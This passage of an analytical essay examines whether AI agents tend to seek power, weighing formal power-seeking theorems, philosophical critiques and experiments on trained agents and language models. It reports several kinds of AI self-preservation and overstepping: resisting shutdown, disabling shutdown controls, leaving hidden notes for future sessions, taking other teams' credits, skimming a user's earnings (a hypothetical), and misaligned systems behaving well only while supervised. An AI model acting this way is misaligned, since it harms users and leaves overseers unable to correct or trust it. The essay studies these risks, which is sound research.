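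In the same way, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none. That is dangerous only if agents often can't get moderate resources instead, and Sharadin suggests that a basic income for every agent would provide them. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be more worrying, but many goals don't provide one. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

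He also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. Someone who wants to count all the sand on a beach gets closer with each grain they count. On this view too, extra resources don't promote most goals. A millionaire who wants to buy gum is no closer to having bought it after gaining another dollar.

Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources always seem useful. Sharadin replies that Bostrom hasn't shown that most possible goals are like this. He also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them, since he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not spend his life trying to get them. An agent that tries to acquire extreme resources also has a harder task than one that settles for moderate ones, and may fail in worse ways.

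The gum example is less decisive than it looks. An agent that wanted only gum, and had no better use for a million dollars, might spend it on making sure the shop stayed open. Bostrom's agent that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips has the same kind of reason. Sharadin thinks such reasons are probably very weak, but a weak reason is enough when the agent has no reason against acting on it. So we again need to know what else the agent cares about.

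The theorems don't have the gap that Sharadin finds in Bostrom's argument, because they always compare specified options, as when the boat leaves the harbour rather than shut down. But Sharadin's question also applies to the theorems, since they don't establish how often real agents will face a choice between one option that closes off nearly everything and another that doesn't.

### Where the theorems apply

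Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorems cover environments with a finite number of states. They assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and how likely each action is to lead to any other state, but real agents often know neither.

Thorstad also objects that the agents are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, yet the theorems model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning, which capture only part of human thought. This objection is stronger against claims about how real systems will behave than against the proofs. A reward function can represent a very complicated goal, and the proofs don't depend on how the agent works out its policy.

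The need for matching options is a tighter restriction. If the doorway of the right room in the two-room environment sticks one time in a hundred, costing the agent an extra step, plans through the left room no longer have the exact matches through the right room that the swap proof needs. A reward function that only just favours the left room over shutdown might favour shutdown after the swap. More goals may still favour the right room than the left, but this proof can't guarantee it.

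If the agent maximises average reward, a delay before it reaches its final state makes no difference. But irregular random transitions among the states where it ends up can still prevent the match.

Reversible actions cause a different problem, because if an agent can get from every state to every other, no move permanently removes an option. At γ = 1, every state has the same POWER, so the agent has no state with higher POWER to seek. Shutdown is an exception in the theorems only because the model makes it permanent, whereas people switch most machines back on. An agent that expected to be switched back on with its goals unchanged might lose only time by shutting down, and so have less reason to resist.

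### Detours through power

Turner himself corrected an early mistake about what the mathematics showed. He published the correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, in late 2019, after the AI researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had raised the problem.

One theorem divided a state's POWER among the paths leading from it. Under the theorem, if one set of paths contributed 2K times as much POWER as another, the first set was at least K times as likely to contain the best path. This could not be used to predict behaviour from POWER, because calculating the contributions required already knowing how likely each path was to be optimal. The proof was sound, but Turner conceded that the result was "a bit tautological".

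He used a student's choice of school to illustrate a related point, that the option that gives more power can be the worse one for most goals. College leads to either of two careers. Trade school leads to a third, and its graduates can still go to college afterwards. Trade school gives the student more power because it keeps all three careers open, while college keeps open only two. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one for the student, and the student would rather start it sooner, going straight to college is better two times in three, because trade school would only delay the career.

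The 2021 paper's example in which seeking POWER is a mistake for most goals has the same structure. In both cases, the detour is better on average across goals but worse for most of them. One student in three would be best off in the trade and loses a whole career by going to college, while the other two lose only some time by going to trade school first.

Turner had hoped to prove that from any starting point, agents tend to seek states that give them more control over the future. The 2021 theorems remove the circularity by using symmetry to compare options, which doesn't require knowing in advance how often each option is optimal. But they establish the tendency only where their conditions hold.

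Gaining power may be worth a detour more often in situations the theorems don't cover. In the discussion of Turner's correction, one commenter suggested that a powerful position is more robust to mistakes, because an agent with many routes to its goal can still reach it if some are closed. A student unsure whether the college will still be open next year might sensibly learn a trade first. Turner agreed that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead. So although uncertainty makes the theorems harder to apply, it may also make power more attractive.

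### Near-absolute power

Tarsney observes that Gallow and Thorstad mainly argue that instrumental convergence lacks support, and don't claim to show that agents won't seek power. He agrees that when we know almost nothing about an agent's goals, no ranking of options by power can predict its choices in every situation. But he thinks one kind of power would attract almost any agent that maximises expected utility.

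Absolute power, in his sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that had it could choose its favourite outcome, so no other position could be better. Near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because a small change in what an agent can bring about makes only a small change in its expected utility.

Whether the agent would take risks to get such power depends on what it expects otherwise. Suppose its best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst has a utility of 0, and that a bid for absolute power leads to the best outcome if it succeeds and the worst if it fails. An agent that expects a utility of 0.3 without the bid should make it if the chance of success is above 30%, while one that expects 0.99 should do so only if the chance is above 99%. An agent that expects to do well without power may therefore not seek it, even if it would accept power that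 came without risk.

Tarsney limits the claim in another way. If AI agents live in a world with many powerful actors, much as people do now, none of them may be able to get anything like absolute power. Trying to get it could also be dangerous and could mean giving up things the agent wants, such as a quiet life. In that case, instrumental convergence might be of little use for predicting how the agents would behave. He adds that for someone worried about catastrophe, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough reason for concern.

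This reply answers Thorstad's question about degree better than the 2021 theorems do, because it concerns control over nearly everything. But it only partly answers Gallow's. As Tarsney acknowledges, absolute power may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough. For example, an agent that wants a history in which it never sought control can't get one by seeking control. The reply works best for agents that care about results and little about how they come about.

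### What this does to the case for a shared end

Land argues that shared means become shared ends, starting from the premise that any advanced intelligence has Omohundro's drives, whatever else it wants. If the sceptics are right, nobody has established that premise for most of the drives, so his argument has no established starting point. Tarsney's reply supports part of the premise, but mainly for agents with a good chance of getting near-absolute power.

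The sceptics' case doesn't rule out final-goal convergence by other routes. The argument from moral insight doesn't depend on agents seeking power, so their case doesn't weaken it. But Gallow does support one drive on Omohundro's list, the tendency to keep one's present desires, and that is the drive that counts against final-goal convergence.

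## Does "most reward functions" describe the goals agents will have?

On the statistical reading, agents with different goals use the same means. This predicts what real agents will do only if their goals are distributed roughly as in the theorems' count of possible goals, which gives every rearrangement of a reward function the same weight. The theorems don't show that real agents' goals are distributed this way.

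In a footnote to their voting comparison, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit (the set of all rearrangements of one reward function) than others. They say that without further information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking wherever the theorems apply. But we do know that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

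The count is still a useful measure of how strongly the choice of goals would have to lean towards shutdown to cancel the tendency to avoid it. In the harbour with nine islands, nine goals favour leaving for every one that favours shutdown. If builders were nine times as likely to pick any given goal that favours shutdown as any given goal that doesn't, the boat would be equally likely to leave or shut down. If they were 81 times as likely, it would leave only one time in ten. Where Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least 500 times as many reward functions favour one option as the other, the bias towards the other would have to be at least 500 to one to make the two equally likely.

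Biases that strong are ordinary in engineering. Many more kettles switch off at 100°C than at 43°C, though the two temperatures get equal weight in a count of possible settings. However, developers can't set an AI system's goals as precisely as they can set a thermostat.

### An agent that prefers shutdown

Thorstad asks why the rest of an orbit should be any evidence about a particular agent. His example is an agent in the two-room environment that values shutdown at 3, the upper and lower states of the left room at 2, those of the right room at 1, and the start and both doorways at 0. This agent shuts down. It would go right if shutdown swapped values with either of those two states in the right room, and left if the swap were with either of the two in the left room.

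The orbit has 1,680 members. If the agent maximises average reward, shutting down is the only best choice under 321 of them, entering one of the rooms is better under 1,210, and the two options tie under the other 149. But the agent acts on its own values, so the other members of the orbit play no part in its decisions. Thorstad calls facts about them "motivationally inert".

He suggests that the theorems are meant as a claim about luck. On this reading, an agent that prefers shutdown could easily have had the same values assigned to different outcomes, so if we train many such agents, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. He objects with an example about himself. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. He doesn't find it plausible that with different parents, genes and upbringing he could easily have valued them the other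 way round.

Adding more ways to harm her makes little difference. Suppose he values helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at 1, −100, −150 and −500. A crime is the best option under 18 of the 24 rearrangements of these values, but he thinks having the extra options hardly raises the chance that he would have become a criminal.

A defender of the theorems can reply that the count of reward functions is a starting point for people who know nothing about an agent's values, and that what Thorstad knows about human upbringing should replace it. That is correct, but it considerably weakens the case for applying the count to AI systems, because developers also know something about how they train them and so aren't totally ignorant of their values.

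A stronger objection to Thorstad is that we have seen how billions of people turn out but have no comparable experience of superintelligent agents. He expects that a superintelligence would reliably conclude that eliminating itself was better than disempowering humanity, even if its training data and capacity for moral learning were imperfect. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could push the other way. A system with misaligned goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would therefore earn high rewards, which would strengthen the misaligned goals behind its good behaviour. If so, goals that motivate power-seeking would be more common among trained agents than in a count that gives every reward function equal weight.

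Both predictions depend on how training works, which Turner and colleagues' 2021 model leaves out. If Thorstad is right that training rarely scrambles an agent's values, agents that developers train in similar ways should tend to have similar values. Their final goals would then be less varied than the count of reward functions suggests. This doesn't support Land, though, because Thorstad expects capable agents to learn moral values.

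### Dreamland

In his other objection, Thorstad changes the environment instead of the goal. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. An agent there can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Every state in Dreamland is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, the visit distributions it offers contain a copy of those in either room. By Proposition 6.9, entering Dreamland is then optimal at least as often as entering the left room for most reward functions, and the same is true of the right room. By the reasoning used to predict that agents would avoid shutdown, we should also predict that they will enter Dreamland.

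We can make the same change to the harbour by replacing shutdown with a marina of 91 berths. The boat can move between berths but never leave the marina. There are now 100 places where it could end up, and in an orbit without ties, the best of them is a berth in 91% of cases. The boat therefore stays in 91% of cases, whereas it left in 90% when there was a single shutdown state. Yet the harbour master may see no important difference between a boat that has shut down and one that is moored in the marina.

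Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents really would enter Dreamland, developers could easily remove the danger by teaching their systems about Dreamland. If instead a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike, and so value them alike, then counting states is the wrong way to predict what it will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

He has some sympathy with the second answer, which does seem more natural. An agent that wants paperclips has no reason to go where there are none, however many kinds of sheep it could find there. But a defender who accepts the second answer could still argue by counting, using the differences that goals respond to instead of states.

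### Counting features instead of states

Turner has since worked out a version of the theorems that does this. He considers most rearrangements of a practical objective implausible, because no simple rule would explain why one state gets a high reward and another a low one. A programmer who rewards Pac-Man for eating dots bases the reward on a few features of the situation and chooses how much weight each gets, rather than setting a separate reward for every arrangement of the maze.

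In a simplified version of one of his examples, a robot can go left or right. On the left, it can settle in either of two rooms with a triangle on the floor. On the right, it can settle in one room with a circle or either of two with a star. If each room has its own reward and there are no ties, the best of the five rooms is on the right in 3/5 of the orbit. If the reward instead depends only on the shape, the orbit consists of the six ways to assign three different weights to the triangle, the circle and the star. The robot then goes left only if the triangle has the highest weight, so it goes right in 2/3 of the orbit.

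Features can also weaken the tendency. Suppose an agent can reach a thousand outcomes by staying alive but only one by dying. If its reward can depend only on whether it is alive, there are just two weights to rearrange, one for being alive and one for being dead, and half the arrangements give death the higher reward.

Sometimes rearranging the weights doesn't change what the agent does. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an agent's iron and coal, and going right gains a unit of each while going left loses a unit of each. With weights of 3 and −1, the agent goes right, and with weights of 1 and −3, it goes left. Swapping the weights changes neither choice, because the choice depends only on whether the weights add up to more than zero, and swapping them doesn't change their sum. We might well expect a real system to gather iron and coal, but only because designers are more likely to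 reward having them than to penalise it.

Turner's general condition is that whenever a plausible goal favours the smaller set of outcomes, each swap used in the proof must turn it into another plausible goal that favours the larger set. This condition is easier to defend than weighting all rearrangements of states equally, but someone still has to say which goals are plausible.

It also explains what went wrong in the marina. If the boat's goal depends on which island it reaches but not on which berth it uses, all 91 berths count as one outcome, and the boat again leaves in 90% of cases. If its goal also depends on the berth, it stays in 91% of cases. The prediction therefore depends on which features matter to the boat, which the theorems don't specify.

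In Turner's framework, the same choice explains why the tendency can disappear when goals concern whole histories, as Gallow's do. Suppose an agent can still choose actions after it dies, but they no longer have any effect. If its goal can depend on the exact sequence of actions, there are as many histories it could prefer after dying as there are if it survives. But if its goal can depend only on what it observes, dying leaves a single possible history, while surviving may leave many.

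### Easy and hard to please

Even if every rearrangement were equally likely, we might still need to know which orbit an agent's goal came from. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two positions. With three possible outcomes, it works as follows:

- In the first position, the agent can remove one outcome and face an equal chance of the other two.
- In the second, it can boost one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

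An agent that is easy to please gives two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third 0. Its expected utility is 1 if it removes the bad outcome and 3/5 + 1/5 = 0.8 if it boosts a good one. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. Its expected utility is 0.5 if it removes a bad outcome and 0.6 if it boosts the good one. So the first agent prefers removal and the second prefers boosting, however we rearrange their utilities among the outcomes.

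Tarsney's Proposition 5 follows from this. Nearly all agents choose the first position if nearly all are easy to please, and the second if nearly all are hard to please. Both cases are consistent with his three assumptions about random utility functions. He concludes that no complete ranking of positions, by power or by anything else, can predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose under every distribution that meets those assumptions.

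The agent's preference depends on the utility of the middle outcome. If the best outcome has a utility of 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m, removal is worth (1 + m)/2 and boosting is worth (3 + m)/5, so removal is better when m is more than 1/3. If we draw the three utilities independently from a uniform distribution, the agent prefers removal with probability 2/3. A different distribution could easily make it more likely to prefer boosting.

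This complicates the idea that agents with different goals will want the same means. Two agents could rank all three outcomes in the same order and still want different kinds of power. One would want protection against the worst outcome, and the other a better chance of the best. Tarsney's result doesn't affect cases where one position is clearly more powerful, and he still expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents. But when neither position is clearly more powerful, we need to know something about how agents come to have their utilities.

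### Reward functions and learned goals

Predicting the goals of most AI systems requires knowing about training. In the theorems, a reward function stands for a goal, but in training it is a signal that developers use to change a system's behaviour. Turner now considers it a misconception that reward functions specify a system's goals, and he has attached a warning about this to his own work on features. In his view, a reward is more like a setting for how much a particular experience changes the system. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, and those computations need not represent the reward.

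The same reward function could produce different goals on different occasions, just as a dog that gets a biscuit whenever it sits by the back door may come to value biscuits, the person who gives them, or that spot by the door. Different reward functions could also produce the same goal. A count of the reward functions that programmers might write is therefore not a count of the goals that their systems might end up with.

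Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to apply the theorems to learned goals. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, meaning internal representations of outcomes it favours or disfavours, and model this goal as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. The goals that would explain the agent's behaviour in training make up the "training-compatible goal set". A goal belongs to this set if, in every state the agent visited in training, the trained agent's action is the best one according to that goal.

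One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, the agent's behaviour is consistent with either of two goals, getting the coin or reaching the end. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar imagine the agent in a new state, where it can either shut down or do something else. Suppose none of the states it can reach from there came up in training. We can then exchange the rewards of any two of those states, and the new goal will be just as compatible with training as the old one. If a goal favours shutdown, exchanging shutdown's reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting produces a compatible goal that favours staying on. With n suitable states, there are n such exchanges. The conclusion, using Turner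 and Tadepalli's theorem, is that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. (Strictly, this holds within each group of goals that differ only by such rearrangements, and it counts ties as avoiding shutdown.)

A state is suitable if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. Suppose a robot can reach a charging point in two steps and return to it every second step after that. Its discounted visits add up to γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, which is about 4.7 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.67 at γ = 0.5, so the charging point is suitable only for the more patient robot. As γ rises, more states become suitable, and the guaranteed majority grows.

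The comparison is with one visit because Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent keeps receiving it at every step. At γ = 0.9, shutdown would then be worth ten visits, and swapping its reward with the charging point's would no longer guarantee that the robot left. So this proof depends partly on how one models shutdown.

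Krakovna and Kramar list their other assumptions and invite further work on how likely they are to hold. They assume that the number of states and actions is finite, rewards are never negative, the agent is patient, and the new situation leads to no state that the agent saw in training. They also assume that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely.

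This last assumption brings back the equal weighting that Thorstad objects to, though now only for states the agent has never seen. That is an improvement, because training does leave some things open. But CoinRun suggests that agents don't choose goals for unseen states at random. If every assignment of rewards to those states were equally likely, moving the coin should have made the agent's destination unpredictable. Instead, the agent ran to the end of the level, one of two simple goals that fitted its training.

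The same could happen with shutdown. Suppose a robot has accepted being switched off in a thousand situations during training, and its goal depends on whether an operator has pressed the stop button. It would probably also accept being switched off in a building it had never seen. The proof treats the shutdown state in that building as unconnected with the earlier ones. But a robot that had learned only to avoid punishment might behave differently in a building with no supervisors. Which happens depends on the features that training makes important, and we need experiments to find that out.

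### Do language models have similar preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, provide some evidence about how similar trained systems are. They measured the preferences of 18 open-source and five proprietary language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", then showed each model two at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model tended to pick whichever option came first.

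From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome. Their statistical model gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and sets the probability that a model prefers x to y at

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, a model prefers x about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are.

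Larger models gave more coherent answers. The largest had cyclic preferences (x over y, y over z, and z over x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

The team treated each model's 500 utilities as a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of lists, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had more similar utilities. Their utilities also differed less from those of the four models with the closest MMLU scores. Mazeika and colleagues call this "utility convergence". They suggest that it happens mainly because developers pre-train most large models on much of the same text.

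Part of the trend could come from better measurement. Small models answer less consistently, so their estimated utilities contain more noise, and noise makes two models' estimates look less alike. If two models' underlying preferences have a correlation of 0.8 and half the variation in each set of estimates is noise, the estimates will have a correlation of only 0.4. If a tenth is noise, the correlation will be 0.72. The models would appear to converge even though their underlying preferences had come no closer. Noise probably explains some of the trend, since the study found that answers grow more coherent with scale.

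Similar answers to 500 questions also don't establish that models share a final goal. A model's stated preferences may not predict how it behaves when given a task. Two agents that agree about ordinary outcomes could also disagree about extreme ones, just as an agent that pursues the coin and one that pursues the end of the level behave alike until someone moves the coin.

The answers also don't separate what a model values as an end from what it values as a means. In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues described 20 situations in which one of two starting states was more likely to lead to a good result. The larger models' valuations of the starting states came closer to what one would expect if they valued those states for their likely results. This pattern disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic. A model might therefore prefer an outcome in the main study because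 it would be useful, and two models could give it the same utility for different reasons.

Some of the 500 outcomes are also agent-relative. If two models both want "you" to receive the parrot, their lists will match even though each wants the parrot for itself. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If another model did the same, the two would appear to share a preference, although each would be favoring itself.

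Even if final goals are converging, the power-seeking theorems don't explain it. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the convergence to common training data, which one could test by training similar models on very different collections of text. If they are right, those models should have less similar preferences, but the theorems would hold either way.

If trained agents do have similar preferences, we can learn more about their attitude to power by examining those preferences than by counting the rearrangements. Mazeika and colleagues made a start on this by scoring each outcome for how much power it would give an AI, then comparing the scores with the models' utilities. At every scale, models had a moderately strong tendency to favour outcomes that would give them power without coercion. Larger models were generally averse to power that involved coercion, though a few with high MMLU scores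 still favoured it.

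## Does seeking power as a means lead to wanting it as an end?

Power could be one of the final goals that trained models come to share. Land thinks it must be, because he holds that every end is a means that grew until it was pursued for its own sake. Whether he is right depends on how goals form and change, which the theorems don't cover.

Turner and colleagues keep each agent's reward function fixed, so an agent that repeatedly passes through high-power states to reach its goals values those states no more than it did at the start. The orbit also contains reward functions that do value those states for their own sake, but nothing in the model turns one kind of reward function into the other.

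Turner and Tadepalli come closer, because their theorem covers agents whose choices result from learning. But it counts how many settings of the training reward lead to each set of outcomes. In a comparison between leaving the harbour and shutting down, a boat that leaves for an island and one that leaves to stay in the bay both count as leaving, even though their goals differ.

Anyone who thinks that seeking power as a means leads to wanting it as an end has to describe a process that would cause this. The main candidates are training, imitation of human text, and selection among competing systems.

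### What comes before reward

In the clearest demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained small neural networks to play a maze game with keys and locked chests. The agents earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

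The agent took detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This reduced its discounted reward, because later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, for example, a chest ten steps away is worth about 90% of its full reward, but only about 55% if the agent first takes a fifty-step detour for spare keys. Occasionally the agent went to the corner of the screen where the game displays the keys it already holds, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them.

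Langosco and colleagues suggest how this happened. In training, collecting keys went together with reward, and the agent collected keys more often than it earned rewards, so "collect keys" was an easier goal to learn than "open chests". Nothing corrected the mistake, because hoarding keys does no harm when they are scarce. They compare this with evolution, which left people caring more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. An agent could come to want power as an end in the same way, if money, computing time or passwords took the place of keys.

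But the mistake may be easy to prevent. In CoinRun, the agent ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, but it did this far less often when researchers put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the same idea to keys and chests, by identifying mazes that distinguish an agent that values only chests from one that also values keys. The two agents behave much alike in most mazes with three keys and ten chests, but they usually behave differently in mazes with ten keys and three chests, because the agent that values keys makes long detours to get them all. This suggests that developers who want an agent to treat money as a means should include training tasks in which extra money is useless and takes effort to get.

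Thorstad doubts that the result carries over to language models, which have learned from text on nearly every subject. When he suggested the key-hoarding strategy to GPT-4o, it replied that hoarding would be counterproductive because the game gives points for chests. He is probably right that a language model would understand the rules, but an agent can know that something is only a means and still pursue it as an end, as a miser does with money.

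### Turner on power for its own sake

Turner has since argued that training has a decent chance of producing agents that want power for its own sake. He reasons that developers reward agents for completing tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining some power, such as a budget or access to more computers. Training therefore repeatedly strengthens whatever inside the agent led it to gain power. As a result, the agent may develop a general tendency to gain power for itself, even when the user's task doesn't require it.

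Turner imagines an AI that reserves slightly more computing time than it needs "just in case", negotiates too aggressively, and skims a little of its user's earnings into its own Bitcoin wallet. None of this has to be part of a larger plan. It would also be hard to train away by rewarding good behaviour, because an agent that wants power for its own sake may take the same action as one that wants it briefly for the task, and rewarding that action could strengthen either motive. Turner is therefore interested in training signals that depend on what happens inside the model.

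One commenter replied that this was ordinary instrumental convergence. An agent that faces unpredictable tasks is sensible to keep some savings or spare computing time, even if it can't say what it would use them for, much as people buy insurance. The commenter added that every agent has to stop deliberating at some level. A muscle contracts without deliberation, yet the movement still serves the person's purposes. According to another participant, Turner answered that he meant the agent as a whole would seek power, without any broader plan that called for it.

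The commenter is right that either prudence or a desire for resources themselves could explain Turner's milder examples. We can tell the two apart when insurance has no value. A prudent agent stops reserving spare computers when it learns that the project ends tonight and nothing can go wrong before then, while an agent that likes having computers keeps reserving them.

Turner's argument is weakest where it moves from an AI seeking power to complete its task to an AI seeking power for itself. An AI that skimmed money from its user would reduce the user's earnings, so training that measured those earnings accurately would penalise skimming. An agent that learned to value resources might want them for its user or for itself. Both desires would often lead to the same behaviour during training, so it is hard to predict which one the agent would learn.

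### Characters in the training text

Language models first learn by predicting human-written text, a good deal of which is about tyrants, schemers and computers that refuse to be switched off. A model that predicts such characters well can also imitate them. If later training or a prompt makes the model usually behave like one of these characters, it may act as if it values power, even though power has never helped it achieve anything.

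On this route, the model copies characters who already want power for its own sake, so it doesn't turn a means into an end. The route doesn't favour power in particular, because the same text also describes many nurses, hermits and people who turn down promotions. Which characters a model copies would depend on its later training.

There is little direct evidence that seeking power as a means leads to wanting it as an end. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) treat roleplay and learned associations mainly as things that can spoil an experiment, since a model that resists shutdown in a test may only be playing a part. They also say they can't rule out that roleplay is a deep feature of how models work, not just a response to prompts. If it is, the roleplay explanation isn't very reassuring, because a part that a model always plays would have much the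 same effects as a goal.

### Selection among systems

Power-seeking could also become more common without any agent changing its goals. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will vary, that companies will copy the successful ones, and that the traits of the systems that spread fastest will come to dominate. One of his examples compares an agent told never to break the law with one told only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options and will do better whenever breaking the law helps it, so competition favours it.

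Even a small advantage is enough to make a trait common over many generations. Suppose 1% of systems have a trait that makes them leave 5% more copies per generation than the others. They will make up about 57% of the population after 100 generations and about 99% after 200. Hendrycks points out that several generations of AI could pass in minutes.

It is less clear that the trait would be a desire for power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, calls an AI's behaviour selfish if it expands AI's influence at people's expense, even if the AI has no concept of a person. A program that automates a thousand clerks' jobs can be selfish in this sense without wanting anything. Hendrycks also says that agents that do seek power will use it to achieve their goals. His argument, as he states it, better supports shared means than a shared end.

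Selection would favour wanting power as an end only if agents that wanted it this way spread faster than agents that wanted it as a means. This could happen if gathering power before they had a use for it left them better prepared for later. But as long as customers choose which systems to run, an agent that hoards its customers' money is at a disadvantage unless it can hide this. This argument for power as an end therefore depends on people handing over more decisions to agents and checking them less, as Hendrycks expects.

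*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) instead argues from evolution that agents need many values, which they have to trade off against one another, and that an agent obsessed with one goal, such as making paperclips, will never get beyond a very small niche. This argument is less convincing for power than for paperclips, because power is useful in almost every niche. Still, an agent that only accumulated power and never used it would be a poor employee and probably a poor ally.

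### Why an agent might resist the change

An agent with a final goal usually has reason to keep a means from becoming a second final goal, because it judges any new goal by its current one. If an agent that makes paperclips came to value steel for its own sake, it might stop using steel to make them, so its current goal gives it reason to avoid that change.

Land relies on Omohundro's drives, but one of these is the drive to protect one's existing goals, which would give an agent reason to resist coming to want power as an end. Agents may fail to protect their goals, however. The maze agent couldn't protect the goal of opening chests while it was learning to collect keys, because it had never clearly had that goal. An agent's goals might also change too gradually for it to notice. And even if every agent protected its goals perfectly, selection could make wanting power more common by increasing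 the number of agents that had wanted it from the start.

An agent that seeks power as a means would sometimes have reason to welcome wanting it as an end. If others can tell what it values, an agent that values its territory for its own sake may be harder to threaten or buy off than one that would trade territory for paperclips. An agent that wants paperclips might then choose to value territory for its own sake because it expected to make more paperclips that way.

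*SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) tested language models as administrators of a realistic Linux system and found stronger signs of resistance to new goals than of power-seeking. After correction for errors in the automated scoring, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. The resistance fits the idea that agents protect their goals, but a model may also resist a new goal simply because it treats its earlier instructions as having priority.

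### Taking away the usefulness

We can test whether an agent wants power as an end or only as a means, much as we could tell a miser from a saver by what each does when money stops buying anything. We give the agent a task in which power helps and record how often it seeks power. Then we make power useless for the task, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent still seeks it.

It is easy to get a test of whether an agent wants power as an end wrong. The agent has to know that power has stopped being useful for its original goal. Power also has to be useless for its other goals, or the agent may still want it as a means. Finally, seeking power should require the agent to give up something else it wants, because an agent that doesn't care either way may gain power by accident.

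Even then, neither result is conclusive. An agent that keeps seeking power after it stops being useful may be acting out of habit, while one that stops may still value power, but less than following instructions or finishing quickly. Gradually increasing what the agent must give up to get power would help with both problems, since an agent that sacrifices something it clearly wants for useless power probably isn't just acting out of habit.

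By this standard, the keys-and-chests experiment is fairly good evidence. Half the keys were useless, and collecting them reduced the agent's reward. But the agent had never encountered a maze with too many keys, so it may not have been able to distinguish the useless ones.

### Experiments on language models

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran a version of this test on ten language models. They wrote seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of credit, and the agent can either follow the budget procedure or take credits from another team. In others, it can disable the controls that are about to shut down its computer, or leave hidden notes for its future sessions. Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for 210 runs per version and 1,680 in all.

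The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table gives the most relevant versions. The counts for the vague policy and the two versions that permitted the shortcut are calculated from the percentage differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Policy on the shortcut | Does the shortcut help with the task? | Official route | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
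| Forbids it | Yes | Open | 4 of 210 |
| Is vague | Yes | Open | 14 of 210 |
| Permits it | Yes | Open | 17 of 210 |
| Permits it | No | Open | 1 of 210 |
| Forbids it | Yes | Blocked | 37 of 210 |

The comparison that separates means from ends is between the two versions that permit the shortcut. Models took the shortcut in about 8% of runs when it helped, but in only one run when it didn't. They also took it most often when there was no other way to finish the task, but telling them that the task was critical made no difference. This suggests that the models took the shortcut mostly as a means.

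What the agents wrote as they worked suggests the same conclusion. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three language models, one of which was also among the ten tested, review the 86 cases. The reviewing models found that the agent took a shortcut to complete the task in 83 cases, and that it had tried the official route first in 74 of those. The researchers also reran three of the tasks with the official route blocked, using the two Gemini models that accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. These models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck.

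Some of these models may still value power for its own sake. One case in 210 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%, even if we treat the runs as independent, which they aren't quite. The shortcuts were also small, and some gave the model little for itself. The stolen credits, for instance, went to the user's team, so a model that wanted power for itself might well have ignored them. The tasks involving the model's own shutdown or its future sessions are more relevant, but each accounts for only 30 of the 210 runs in a version.

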